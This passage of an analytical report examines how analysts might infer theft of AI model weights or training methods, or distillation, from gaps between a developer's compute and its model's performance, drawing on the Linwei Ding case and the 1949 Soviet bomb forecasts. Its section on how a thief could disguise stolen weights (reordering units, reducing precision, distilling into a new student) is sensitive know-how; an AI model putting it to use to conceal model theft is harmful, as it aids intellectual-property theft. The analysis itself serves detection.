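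The hypothetical rival's raw shortfall was 3.9, and allowing for the slowest rate of progress among leading developers left 2.6 unexplained. Distillation reduces that to 1.4 if post-training normally takes half of the compute, or to 2.4 if it takes 10%. An analyst who treats distillation as a full explanation assumes either that post-training takes a very large share of the compute or that the rival's model is smaller and weaker than its scores suggest.

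Distillation may save more compute in research than in the final training run. The survey calls this distillation's most underestimated benefit, because a developer with a rival's reasoning examples doesn't have to work out how to produce them. This should reduce the share of compute that goes into experiments. MiniMax's published accounts end in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the campaign Anthropic observed in early 2026 had this effect.

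If American developers manage to stop Chinese developers from harvesting their models' outputs, and the next Chinese models lag much further behind, that would suggest distillation had mattered a great deal. But the American restrictions on renting chips abroad, which began in November 2026, would slow Chinese developers at about the same time, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

### The trace in the compute figures

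A developer that distils a rival's model still has to pre-train its own model or obtain a base model from someone else. The typical sign is therefore a base model that took about as much compute as its quality would suggest, followed by post-training that took unusually little compute for how much it improved the model. Neither figure includes the teacher model's compute, which the rival supplied.

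Post-training took only about 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU hours, but V3 learned partly from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models. Alibaba similarly used its own earlier QwQ-32B to generate the first reasoning examples for its largest Qwen3 model. An observer can infer from low post-training compute that a model was trained on another model's outputs, but not whose model produced them.

Developers can lawfully distil from a growing number of models. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers, and may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. A Chinese developer could train on outputs from another Chinese developer's model without sending any requests to an American company.

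Distillation can also happen without leaving this trace. If a rival's model only writes the problems or grades the answers, the developer still spends compute on every attempt in reinforcement learning, so its post-training compute looks normal. If the developer mixes text from the rival's model into pre-training, the base model will seem too good for its compute. When an analyst's estimates for both developers cover only pre-training, savings in post-training compute can't explain a difference between the estimates, because neither includes that stage.

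The wording of a model's answers can help identify which other model's outputs it was trained on. Some analysts count the words and phrases a model uses unusually often and look for other models that overuse the same ones. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. Two models can also overuse the same phrases because both were trained on web pages generated by a third model.

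## What stolen weights and stolen methods would each leave behind

A developer that steals a rival's weights gets a finished model. If it steals only the methods, it still has to train its own model, as it would if it trained on the rival's outputs, but it knows how to do so efficiently. Stolen weights and stolen methods should therefore leave different traces in the developer's compute, the timing of its releases and what it can build next.

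### Stolen weights

The weights of a large model fit on a single disk. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek published most of them at one byte each, so the files take up about 670 gigabytes. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and a half. The University of Virginia assessment calls weight files "massive", and a transfer this large might well set off an alarm, but the size alone wouldn't prevent a theft.

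Running DeepSeek's V3 takes few chips. Eight H20s have enough memory to hold it and would cost $80,000 to $104,000 at Epoch AI's prices, whereas DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are better suited to running a stolen model than to training a new one.

Serving the stolen model to the public would take the thief as much compute per answer as it takes the victim. In Erdil's cost model, a million output tokens from V3 cost $1.10. V3's pre-training cost $5.3 million, which would pay for about 4.8 trillion tokens at that rate. A service with 100 million daily users who each received 5,000 tokens would use that many in about ten days. The thief would also avoid paying for the research behind the model, which costs several times as much as the final run, but a popular service would still need many chips.

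The clearest trace would be a sudden jump in performance by a developer that had never released anything nearly as good. Honest developers usually leave a trail of weaker models, technical reports and job advertisements. The Virginia assessment recommends checking power consumption, materials and staffing to find out whether a company uses banned chips. The same checks could reveal that a company never trained the model it sells. But a jump alone is weak evidence, since Alibaba raised Qwen3-235B's score on Epoch AI's index by six points in three months just by training it further.

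A suspiciously early release would be stronger evidence of stolen weights. A developer can distil a rival's model only once it can query that model, but a thief can copy the weights before the rival releases the model. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If another company had launched a model with the same unusual strengths and weaknesses during those weeks, distillation through Anthropic's public service could not have explained it.

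The stolen model should also be the same size as the victim's, so its price and speed should be similar on similar chips. Outsiders can rarely check this for a closed model because they can only roughly estimate its size.

A company that stole a model's weights would have trouble building the next version. It could train the stolen model further, but a new generation would require a large training run and the knowledge to carry it out. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. With 16,000 chips, a run that takes three months on 200,000 would take more than three years. Stealing weights would spare a company with so few chips one such run, but it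 would face the same shortage when the victim released a better model.

The stolen model could make the next version easier to build by helping the thief write code and plan experiments. How much it helps depends on how many copies the thief can run. Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total effective compute just to run its automated research "intern". A thief with DeepSeek's chips who stole the same model could get only a fraction of the work out of it.

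### How a thief could hide stolen weights

The best test for stolen weights is to compare the two models' weights directly. Training starts from random values, so two developers who train the same design on the same text still end up with largely unrelated weights. Training a finished model further usually changes its weights only slightly. If two models' weights match closely, one almost certainly came from the other, or both came from a third. A thief can shuffle the units within a layer without changing the model's answers, so the comparison has to allow for reordering.

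This comparison requires both sets of weights. If the thief published the stolen weights, the victim could identify them within days, so a weight thief has a strong reason to keep its model closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, which is evidence against their having simply copied an American model. They could still have used stolen weights in some other way.

Further training can change a model's style, its test scores and even the name it gives itself. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they consider this weak evidence because the model may have learned the name from AI-written text on the web. Further training doesn't change the model's size, and a developer usually keeps the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Customers can often see how many tokens a service counts in a text, so they can compare two services even if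 both models are closed. A match proves little if the tokenizer is public. But a thief can also remove parts of the model or store its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and hides the similarity in serving cost.

A more careful thief would never release the stolen model and would use it only as a teacher for a student model of its own design. The student would have a different size and serving cost, so none of the comparisons above would reveal the theft. The thief would have to pay for the student's pre-training, and its compute would look the same as that of a developer that had distilled a rival's model through a public service. But the thief would have better access to the teacher than that developer, because it could see the probabilities the teacher assigned to each token, as Alibaba could when it distilled its own models, and nobody could close its account.

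If a rival stole the weights, the victim would have no record of requests from it, but that absence wouldn't prove theft of the weights. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a developer can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct harvesting. The victim's records would then show only ordinary customers.

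### Undisclosed use of an open model

A developer can get much the same benefit without breaking into anything, by starting from an open-weight model and not saying so. In 2024, a small team with members from Stanford University did this when it released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The team claimed that Llama3-V came close to much larger models such as GPT-4V and had cost less than $500 to train. It disclosed that it had built on Meta's Llama 3 but didn't mention MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model that the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University had released earlier that month.

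Users noticed that the two models had almost the same structure and code. ModelBest had trained its model to read ancient Chinese bamboo strips using images it had never published. When it then tested both models on photographs of the strips, Llama3-V could read them too and made similar mistakes. Two members of the Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

At $2 an hour, $500 buys 250 hours on one H100. An analyst who believed the claim would have seen an enormous mismatch between compute and performance, and rightly suspected that something was missing from the account. The missing part was an open model that the team could have used lawfully with credit. The unpublished images gave ModelBest much stronger evidence than the low cost did, because an independent developer would have been very unlikely to learn the same rare skill with the same errors.

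Outsiders can investigate whether a developer built its model on an undisclosed open base model, because the base model's weights are public. If the developer has published its weights too, anyone can compare the two sets. An analyst should therefore check for an open base model before considering theft of weights, which outsiders have no comparable way to test.

### Stolen methods

A thief who takes methods still needs chips, training data and several months to train a model. Methods that halve the compute needed would reduce the hypothetical rival's raw shortfall from a factor of 3.9 to about 2, whether its researchers invented them, learned them lawfully from others or stole them.

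Dates can help a little. A thief who steals methods has to adapt them to its own hardware and then train a model, and the final run alone can take weeks. A run the size of Kimi K2's would take 35 to 58 days on a cluster like DeepSeek's. A model released within days of the theft therefore couldn't have been built with the stolen methods. A release six months after the theft would fit theft, but also a researcher changing jobs six months before the release.

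The details of the model can provide better evidence. Shared arbitrary choices are more suspicious than shared good ideas, such as using a mixture of experts, which are likely to occur to several people. If a rival's model had the same unexplained constants as the victim's, or repeated a mistake that the victim had never published, coincidence would be hard to believe. Usually only the victim could recognise such a match, and the victim would still have to rule out that a former employee had remembered the constants. That might also be a breach of confidence, but it wouldn't require an intruder.

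### Research compute as a sign of stolen methods

A developer that steals methods can skip many of the experiments that led to them, so its research compute may be more revealing than its training compute. Final training runs would then take up an unusually large share of its total compute. OpenAI's share was 9.6%. If OpenAI had needed only half its experiments, the share would have been about 17.5%, and with a tenth of them, about 52%.

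Denain and Wu expected follower labs that steal nothing to show the same pattern, because they can also skip experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Even so, a theft would be hard to detect this way. A lab that skipped half of OpenAI's experiments would have a share of 17.5%, which is lower than MiniMax's actual share. A thief would have to skip most of its experiments to stand out clearly. It might not want to, since it has to check that the stolen methods work on its own chips and data, and it could use the time it saved to test its own ideas. An outsider also needs the company's accounts to calculate the share. Denain and Wu hope that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic will provide more figures.

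### The explanations compared

The table below shows what to expect if only one explanation applies and the developer doesn't disguise it. "Reduced" means less compute than the model's performance would normally require.

| Explanation | Training compute | Research compute | Timing | Serving cost | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Almost none | Almost none | Sudden jump, possibly before the victim's own release | Similar to the victim's | Small improvements, then a stall without another theft |
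| Stolen methods | Reduced | Reduced | Months after the theft | Depends on the thief's own design | Good until the methods become outdated |
| Distillation | Reduced, mainly in post-training | Reduced | After the teacher becomes available | Depends on the student's size | Depends on access to a better teacher |
| Undisclosed open base model | Only the added training | Reduced | Soon after the base model's release | Similar to the base model's | Depends on the next open model |
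| Better methods | Reduced | Normal or high | Usually gradual | Often low | Continued progress |
| Hidden chips | Normal, but above the outside estimate | Normal, but above the outside estimate | Normal | Depends on the developer's own design | Continued progress while the chips last |

A lab that stole its methods differs from one that developed better methods itself mainly in how much compute it used for research, which outsiders can rarely see. The next release is easier to observe, but an analyst may have to wait a year for it, and a thief with lasting access to the victim's systems could steal again. If a developer released several strong models in a row and published steadily improving methods that others could reproduce, a single theft of weights would be a poor explanation for its results.

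Combinations are harder to recognise. A developer that used smuggled chips to train its own model on the outputs of a stolen private model would have substantial training compute, a believable series of earlier models and a serving cost different from the stolen model's. It would look much like a developer that had distilled a rival's model and owned more chips than anyone had counted.

### The Linwei Ding case

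The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The total was more than 1,000 files, according to a 2025 indictment. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

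By then Ding had founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In one of its documents, the company claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Zhisuan later developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

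Ding took methods, meaning unpublished know-how in general, but no model weights. According to NDTV Profit, the material included designs for Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Such knowledge can help a developer build a cluster and keep its chips busy. If it raised utilisation from 15% to 35%, the range that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers, the same chips would do 2.3 times as much training. The model's performance would then look too high for a compute estimate based on the number of chips, but not for one made by multiplying parameters by tokens, because training the model would still take the same number of operations.

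A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000.

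The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts restored, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake, which MiraclePlus denies. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The sanctions don't settle whether the Chinese government was involved, because the State Department accused Zhisuan only of engaging in or benefiting from the theft.

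Prosecutors built the case on copied files and Ding's business dealings, without needing a model that performed too well for its compute. Such a mismatch probably could never have exposed him. When Ding left Google, he had been talking to investors for about a year, but Zhisuan was still proposing to build the platform on which others would train models.

### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

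By November 2026, no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, but developers clearly consider it possible. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that state-backed hackers or employees could gain access to its models, and that spies might apply for jobs under false identities (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the filing describes model weights as prime targets for state espionage. Anthropic wrote that attempts to distil its models had already happened, but the reported passages on hacking describe only what could happen. A company that knew of a major theft but told investors only that one was possible would risk being sued for misleading them, so the wording is some evidence that Anthropic knew of no such theft,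 though it could have missed one.

Criminals have reached less valuable models. The AI hosting company Fireworks reported two breaches in October 2026, and in some cases the intruders gained access to partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Investigators blamed the first breach on a criminal group seeking money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). The people behind the second remain unidentified. The breaches show that hackers can reach models through a supplier, but nothing connects either breach to a state or to a leading developer's weights.

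Victims don't reliably notice or report thefts, which weakens the lack of a confirmed case as evidence that none has happened. Ding made his uploads over almost a year and was still working at Google seven months after the last one, which suggests that Google hadn't noticed them. A company that discovers a theft may tell only the government, or nobody. In April 2026, nine companies received US Senate letters with questions about whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about security threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

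## The Soviet atomic test of 1949 as a precedent

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, nearly four years before the date that American intelligence had considered most likely based on Soviet resources. Early the next year, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to Soviet agents. The case is a good precedent for treating a mismatch between a rival's resources and its performance as a sign of theft only if the theft was why the test came earlier than expected.

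### What the analysts counted

One way to get the material for an atomic bomb is to make plutonium. A country has to mine uranium ore, refine it into metal and put the metal in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium. Reactors of the 1940s also needed a moderator, either heavy water or very pure graphite, to slow the neutrons and keep the chain reaction going. An outsider can try to estimate the country's supplies of uranium and moderator and count its reactors and chemical plants.

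The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had the job of forecasting the first Soviet bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that its analysts started with uranium because geological surveys seemed to make the supply measurable. The United States had a near-monopoly on rich ore, with a uranium content of at least 50%, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 to 2%. An American and British trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

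Little information came out of the Soviet Union, so the analysts filled the gaps with American experience. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had first run in December 1942. The United States tested its first bomb 31 months later. At the same pace, the Soviets would have a bomb in January 1950, a date the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

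The later forecasts were less accurate. In December 1947 the office thought a Soviet bomb almost impossible before 1951 and doubtful before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman the forecast that remained in place until the test. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

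A year later the analysts had better evidence but kept both dates. A State Department memo on the joint agency estimate of 1 July 1949 explains their reasoning. They had proof of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they would not have enough heavy water to produce fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts had not heard even a rumour that the Soviets had reactor-grade graphite. But they had found signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The memo cautions that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

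Published accounts give different dates for the 1948 forecast. Steury dates it to 1 July. Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute, dates Hillenkoetter's memo to 6 July. Both dates can be right if the agencies finished their report on 1 July, as they did in 1949, and Hillenkoetter wrote to Truman five days later. One online copy of the memo is dated 25 July, but this is probably a mistake, because Steury's notes also give 6 July.

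The two accounts also differ on when the forecast last appeared. Steury gives 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr found that the CIA repeated the forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, so Steury's date is correct only for the period before the test.

By 20 September the CIA's director, Hillenkoetter, had reason to doubt the forecast. An American weather plane had collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September. On 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report on the radioactivity, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. The report listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause, followed by a volcano, gases from an American plutonium plant and an accident at a Russian one. Burr thinks the forecast was repeated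 because the analysts who wrote it had little contact with the agency's scientific intelligence work.

### How early the test came

The size of the surprise depends on the forecast used for comparison:

| Forecast | Date given | How early the test came |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, June 1947, if the Soviets matched the American pace | January 1950 | 4 months |
| CIA, July 1948, earliest possible | Mid-1950 | 10 months |
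| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months |
| American agencies, July 1949, if the Soviets used only heavy water | Mid-1951 | 22 months |
| CIA, July 1948, most probable | Mid-1953 | 46 months |

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the error in predicting the date of the Soviet bomb was only "a few months" and added, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was evidently counting from mid-1950. But his own memo had called a bomb by that date only remotely possible, and Senator Brian McMahon, the committee's chairman, read out the most probable date, mid-1953. Hillenkoetter's defence is weak even on its own terms, because the test came ten months before the supposed earliest possible date. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) measures from 1953 and concludes that the Soviets took half the time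 American intelligence had predicted.

Some outsiders' forecasts were closer than the CIA's most probable date. Gordin reports that the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years. In 1946 his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted five. Both forecasts pointed to 1951, about two years too late. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 5 to 20 years in October 1945 and 15 to 20 a month later. Senator Arthur Vandenberg first guessed two years, which was too early, then revised this to no more than five.

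Groves knew far more about uranium supplies than the physicists did, yet his forecasts were mostly worse. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy did slow the Soviets most. But Groves didn't allow for Stalin, who could force the country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. A count of a country's resources doesn't show how much of them its government will devote to one project.

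Many people predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years, though for different reasons, and they kept predicting five years as time passed. Gordin notes that the CIA's two dates fit this pattern, because mid-1950 was five years after the first American bombs and mid-1953 was five years after the CIA made its forecast.

### Uranium, calcium and graphite

The analysts had underestimated Soviet uranium supplies. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Ural Mountains that were poorer than North America's but good enough for a bomb. Western intelligence had no direct evidence of these deposits but had strong indirect evidence from a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

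In December 1946 an engineer from the Bitterfeld plant reported that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. Refiners can use very pure calcium to turn uranium compounds into metal. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an account by Lowenhaupt, one of the American analysts involved, says the Soviets soon required 30 tons a month. American companies made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. A source inside the plant later supplied a shipping document for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German scientists were refining uranium.

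Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up all the uranium the Americans thought the Soviet Union had, including unmined reserves, in less than four years. In June 1947, the analysts reported that the calcium implied two large plutonium reactors, but that the estimated ore could not support a project of that size. They trusted the ore estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

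Steury and Burr criticise the CIA's estimators for neglecting the calcium reports. Lowenhaupt partly disagrees, saying that analysts fed each new calcium figure into the estimates of 1948 and 1949, where it always conflicted with the ore figures. In mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium was enough to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts never gave the calcium figures precedence over the ore figures, which Lowenhaupt attributes to hubris.

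The undercounted ore may not have caused the wrong forecast of the test date. Lowenhaupt puts the initial load for two large American-style reactors at about 200 tons of uranium. In 1947 the Americans already believed that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains more than 400 tons of uranium. Even by that low count, the Soviets had enough uranium for a reactor and a first bomb.

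The July 1948 memo also suggests that the ore count influenced the expected number of bombs more directly than the date of the first one. It reported that the CIA had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves, and it therefore raised the number of bombs expected, to a maximum of 50 in 1955 if the first one came in 1950, but left the date of the first bomb unchanged. The ore count probably affected the date indirectly, by persuading analysts that the Soviets were having difficulty. The British committee, by contrast, based its forecast mainly on uranium, and was wrong by 16 months.

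The Americans' count of heavy water correctly showed a shortage, but it was misleading because the Soviets made the plutonium for their first bomb in a graphite reactor, which didn't need heavy water. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite to save time. Lowenhaupt admits that the calcium offered a clue to this too, because the Soviets demanded a purity suitable for graphite reactors, while heavy-water reactors could tolerate many more impurities.

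The mistake with the clearest effect on the earliest date was about when the first Soviet reactor started. It started on Christmas Day 1946, not in mid-1947 or later, as the analysts believed. The Americans had taken 957 days to get from their first reactor to their first test. If the analysts had known the correct start date, their method of June 1947 would have given a date 957 days later, 8 August 1949, which was three weeks before the Soviet test.

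### What the spies supplied

Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had joined the American project as part of a British team. He told Soviet intelligence about the plutonium bomb, including its implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This spared the Soviets much of the work of finding a design that would explode. The first Soviet device also used implosion, and Lobner writes in a summary on a lecture group's website that espionage may have made it very similar to the Nagasaki bomb.

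Estimates of the time this saved differ. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, puts it at a year or two for all Soviet atomic espionage, not just Fuchs's part. As late as July 1950, when Fuchs was already in prison, the CIA's analysts believed the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the American project. That view is hard to defend, but Gordin's account is a reason for caution about larger estimates. Soviet scientists had begun to work out the physics during the war, and uranium and industry held them back more than physics did, so a stolen design would save them little time if the plutonium wasn't ready.

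The Soviets also learned a good deal without stealing it. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth report, an official history of its bomb project. German specialists, some of them volunteers, worked on Soviet uranium production. Once the Americans had used the bomb, everyone knew it worked. Steury thinks the CIA made too little allowance for any of these advantages or for espionage. Gordin adds that the American forecasts he examined did not explicitly include espionage, and that even Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it.

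At the October hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson came close to inferring theft from the result alone. He doubted that the Soviets had found the best method without help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very good. Johnson was right that they had help, but investigators identified Fuchs from decoded Soviet intelligence messages, not from the date of the test or the design of the bomb.

### How much of the surprise theft explains

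If espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still 22 to 34 months before mid-1953, the date the analysts thought most probable. Theft would then explain about a quarter to a half of the analysts' 46-month error. Their mistakes about Soviet progress and priorities best explain the rest.

The Soviet test came ten months before the earliest date the analysts had thought possible. Theft alone could explain that error, because without espionage the test would have come after mid-1950. But the analysts' wrong starting date for the first Soviet reactor could also explain most or all of it. Lowenhaupt says they generally believed that the reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, six to twelve months too late. The size of the error therefore does not distinguish between the two causes.

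The two explanations may also overlap. Lowenhaupt suggests that the Soviets may have had "full engineering information" when they planned their uranium production. If stolen information helped them start their first reactor sooner, espionage caused part of the error about the reactor. The Soviets may also have needed stolen information to keep up with the American pace after that, since their economy was in much worse condition. An analyst who subtracted the reactor error and then a year or two for espionage could therefore count the same time saved twice.

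The precedent supports taking theft seriously as a possible cause of a mismatch, but gives much less support to inferring theft from the mismatch. Although there were spies, an analyst in September 1949 who blamed them for the whole error would have been wrong about much of what had happened and would have had less reason to look for the uncounted uranium. Similarly, someone who blames theft for a model's performance has less reason to look for uncounted chips.

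### Where the comparison breaks down

The Soviet lag was easier to measure in 1949 than an AI model's lag is now, because a bomb either works or fails, while model performance is a matter of degree. Within four weeks of the test, American and British scientists had analysed the debris and agreed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb. Nobody disputed that the Soviets were about four years behind the United States when they tested it. Analysts can't agree on how far behind a model is. One analyst's estimates for Kimi K3 ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 months, depending on the index and the method.

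Resources also limit bomb-making more strictly than they limit model training. A reactor with too little uranium can't sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb with too little plutonium won't explode. If the analysts had been certain that the Soviets lacked the uranium for even one reactor, they could have ruled out a plutonium bomb. A developer with half the expected compute can still train a model, though it will usually be somewhat weaker.

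Inferring theft from a shortfall in resources is also more plausible for AI than it was for the bomb. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets time and experiments, but they still had to mine the uranium and make the plutonium. If they had more plutonium than their known ore could have produced, they must have had more ore, since a stolen bomb design could not supply either material. Stolen training methods, however, can reduce the compute a model needs, and stolen weights can make training it unnecessary, so a shortfall in compute can be a direct effect of theft.

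In most other respects the analysts of the 1940s had an easier task. Gordin points out that they were watching a single adversary develop a technology whose details the United States already knew. Analysts comparing AI developers must allow for distillation, and they often have to guess the leading model's compute as well as the rival's.

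## How far a mismatch should move a judgment of theft

The hypothetical rival still had an unexplained factor of 1.4 or 2.1 after the allowance for better methods, depending on how fast methods improve. An honest developer could easily show a factor that large, because each estimate behind it could be wrong by a factor of two or three. How much suspicion it justifies depends on how often honest developers would show such a factor, compared with thieves.

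### Combining the errors

Suppose the analyst can put a 90% range around each step. The estimate of the training run's compute is good to within a factor of 2, which is slightly better than Epoch AI claims for its most reliable estimates. Models trained with the same compute differ in performance by the equivalent of a factor of 3 in compute. That may be too low, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggest a factor of 7.6. The saving from better methods is also known to within a factor of 3, which is about the margin over seven months for the estimate of a sixfold yearly saving, with its range of 1 to 50.

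These errors multiply, so the analyst works with their logarithms. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the combined margin M is

$$\ln M = \sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 1.70, \qquad M \approx 5.5$$

An unexplained factor of 1.4 could then be anything from 0.26 to 7.7, and one of 2.1 anything from 0.38 to 11.5. Both ranges include 1, which would leave nothing to explain. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an honest developer would show a factor of at least 1.4 about 37% of the time and at least 2.1 about 24% of the time.

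Better chip counts would barely help, because knowing the exact size of the training run would only reduce the margin from 5.5 to 4.7. Knowing exactly how much compute better methods save would reduce it to 3.7. If the analyst compares the developer's model with a closed model whose compute is known only to within a factor of 10, the margin grows to more than 17.

The errors may also be correlated. A developer that wants to look efficient might both understate its training run and tune its model to the tests, and each would make the mismatch look larger. If all three errors always pointed the same way, the margin would be a factor of 2 × 3 × 3, or 18. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would be about 11. Other errors partly cancel. If some of the developers whose figures went into Scher's catch-up rate understated their compute, the rate is too high, and an analyst who uses it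 subtracts too much from the gap.

Epoch AI accounted for correlated errors when it estimated chip smuggling in 2025. It split the year into three periods and multiplied the figures for all three by one shared random factor, whose 90% range spanned a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. If it had drawn each period's figure independently, high and low draws would have cancelled and made the yearly total look more certain than it was.

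A shared error does more harm when an analyst examines many cases, as happened when the United States monitored Soviet nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty banned tests above 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. Each estimate was accurate to within about a factor of two. If the errors had been independent, a few tests that looked too large would have been strong evidence of cheating. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts had not properly allowed for differences in geology between the American and Soviet test sites. This made Soviet tests look larger than they were and led to false accusations of cheating. Measuring more tests the same way would only have repeated the mistake. Similarly, if Chinese developers report their compute differently from American ones, that difference could affect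 every comparison, so an analyst who finds ten suspicious Chinese models should not count them as independent evidence.

### From errors to odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a judgment. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, an article for intelligence analysts, expresses it in odds:

$$R = P \times L$$

P is the odds of theft before considering the evidence, and R is the odds after. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if there was a theft divided by its probability if there was none.

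Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer stole weights or methods, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose too that a mismatch this large would appear in half of theft cases and a fifth of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio, L, is then 2.5, so the revised odds are 2.5 to 19 and the probability of theft is about 12%. Out of 100 such developers, five would be thieves and 95 would be honest. Two or three of the thieves would show the mismatch, and so would 19 of the honest developers.

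All three inputs are guesses. In experiments that the CIA article describes, students judged the odds after drawing poker chips, and researchers could calculate the right answer because they knew the mix of colours, but nobody knows what share of developers are thieves. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* cites a Google report that hackers increasingly target proprietary models and source code, which is a reason not to start with a probability of theft near zero. An analyst who counts distillation as theft would start far above 5% for the companies that Anthropic accused, but mostly because of Anthropic's account records rather than any mismatch.

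The next table changes one input at a time:

| Probability before the evidence | Mismatch if theft | Mismatch if innocent | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 5% | 25% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 34% |

The starting probability changes the result most, but it has to come from other evidence, such as signs of a break-in. Of the other two inputs, the false alarm rate (how often innocent developers show the mismatch) matters more. Reducing it from 20% to 5% would quadruple the odds of theft, while raising the share of thieves who show a mismatch to 100% would only double them.

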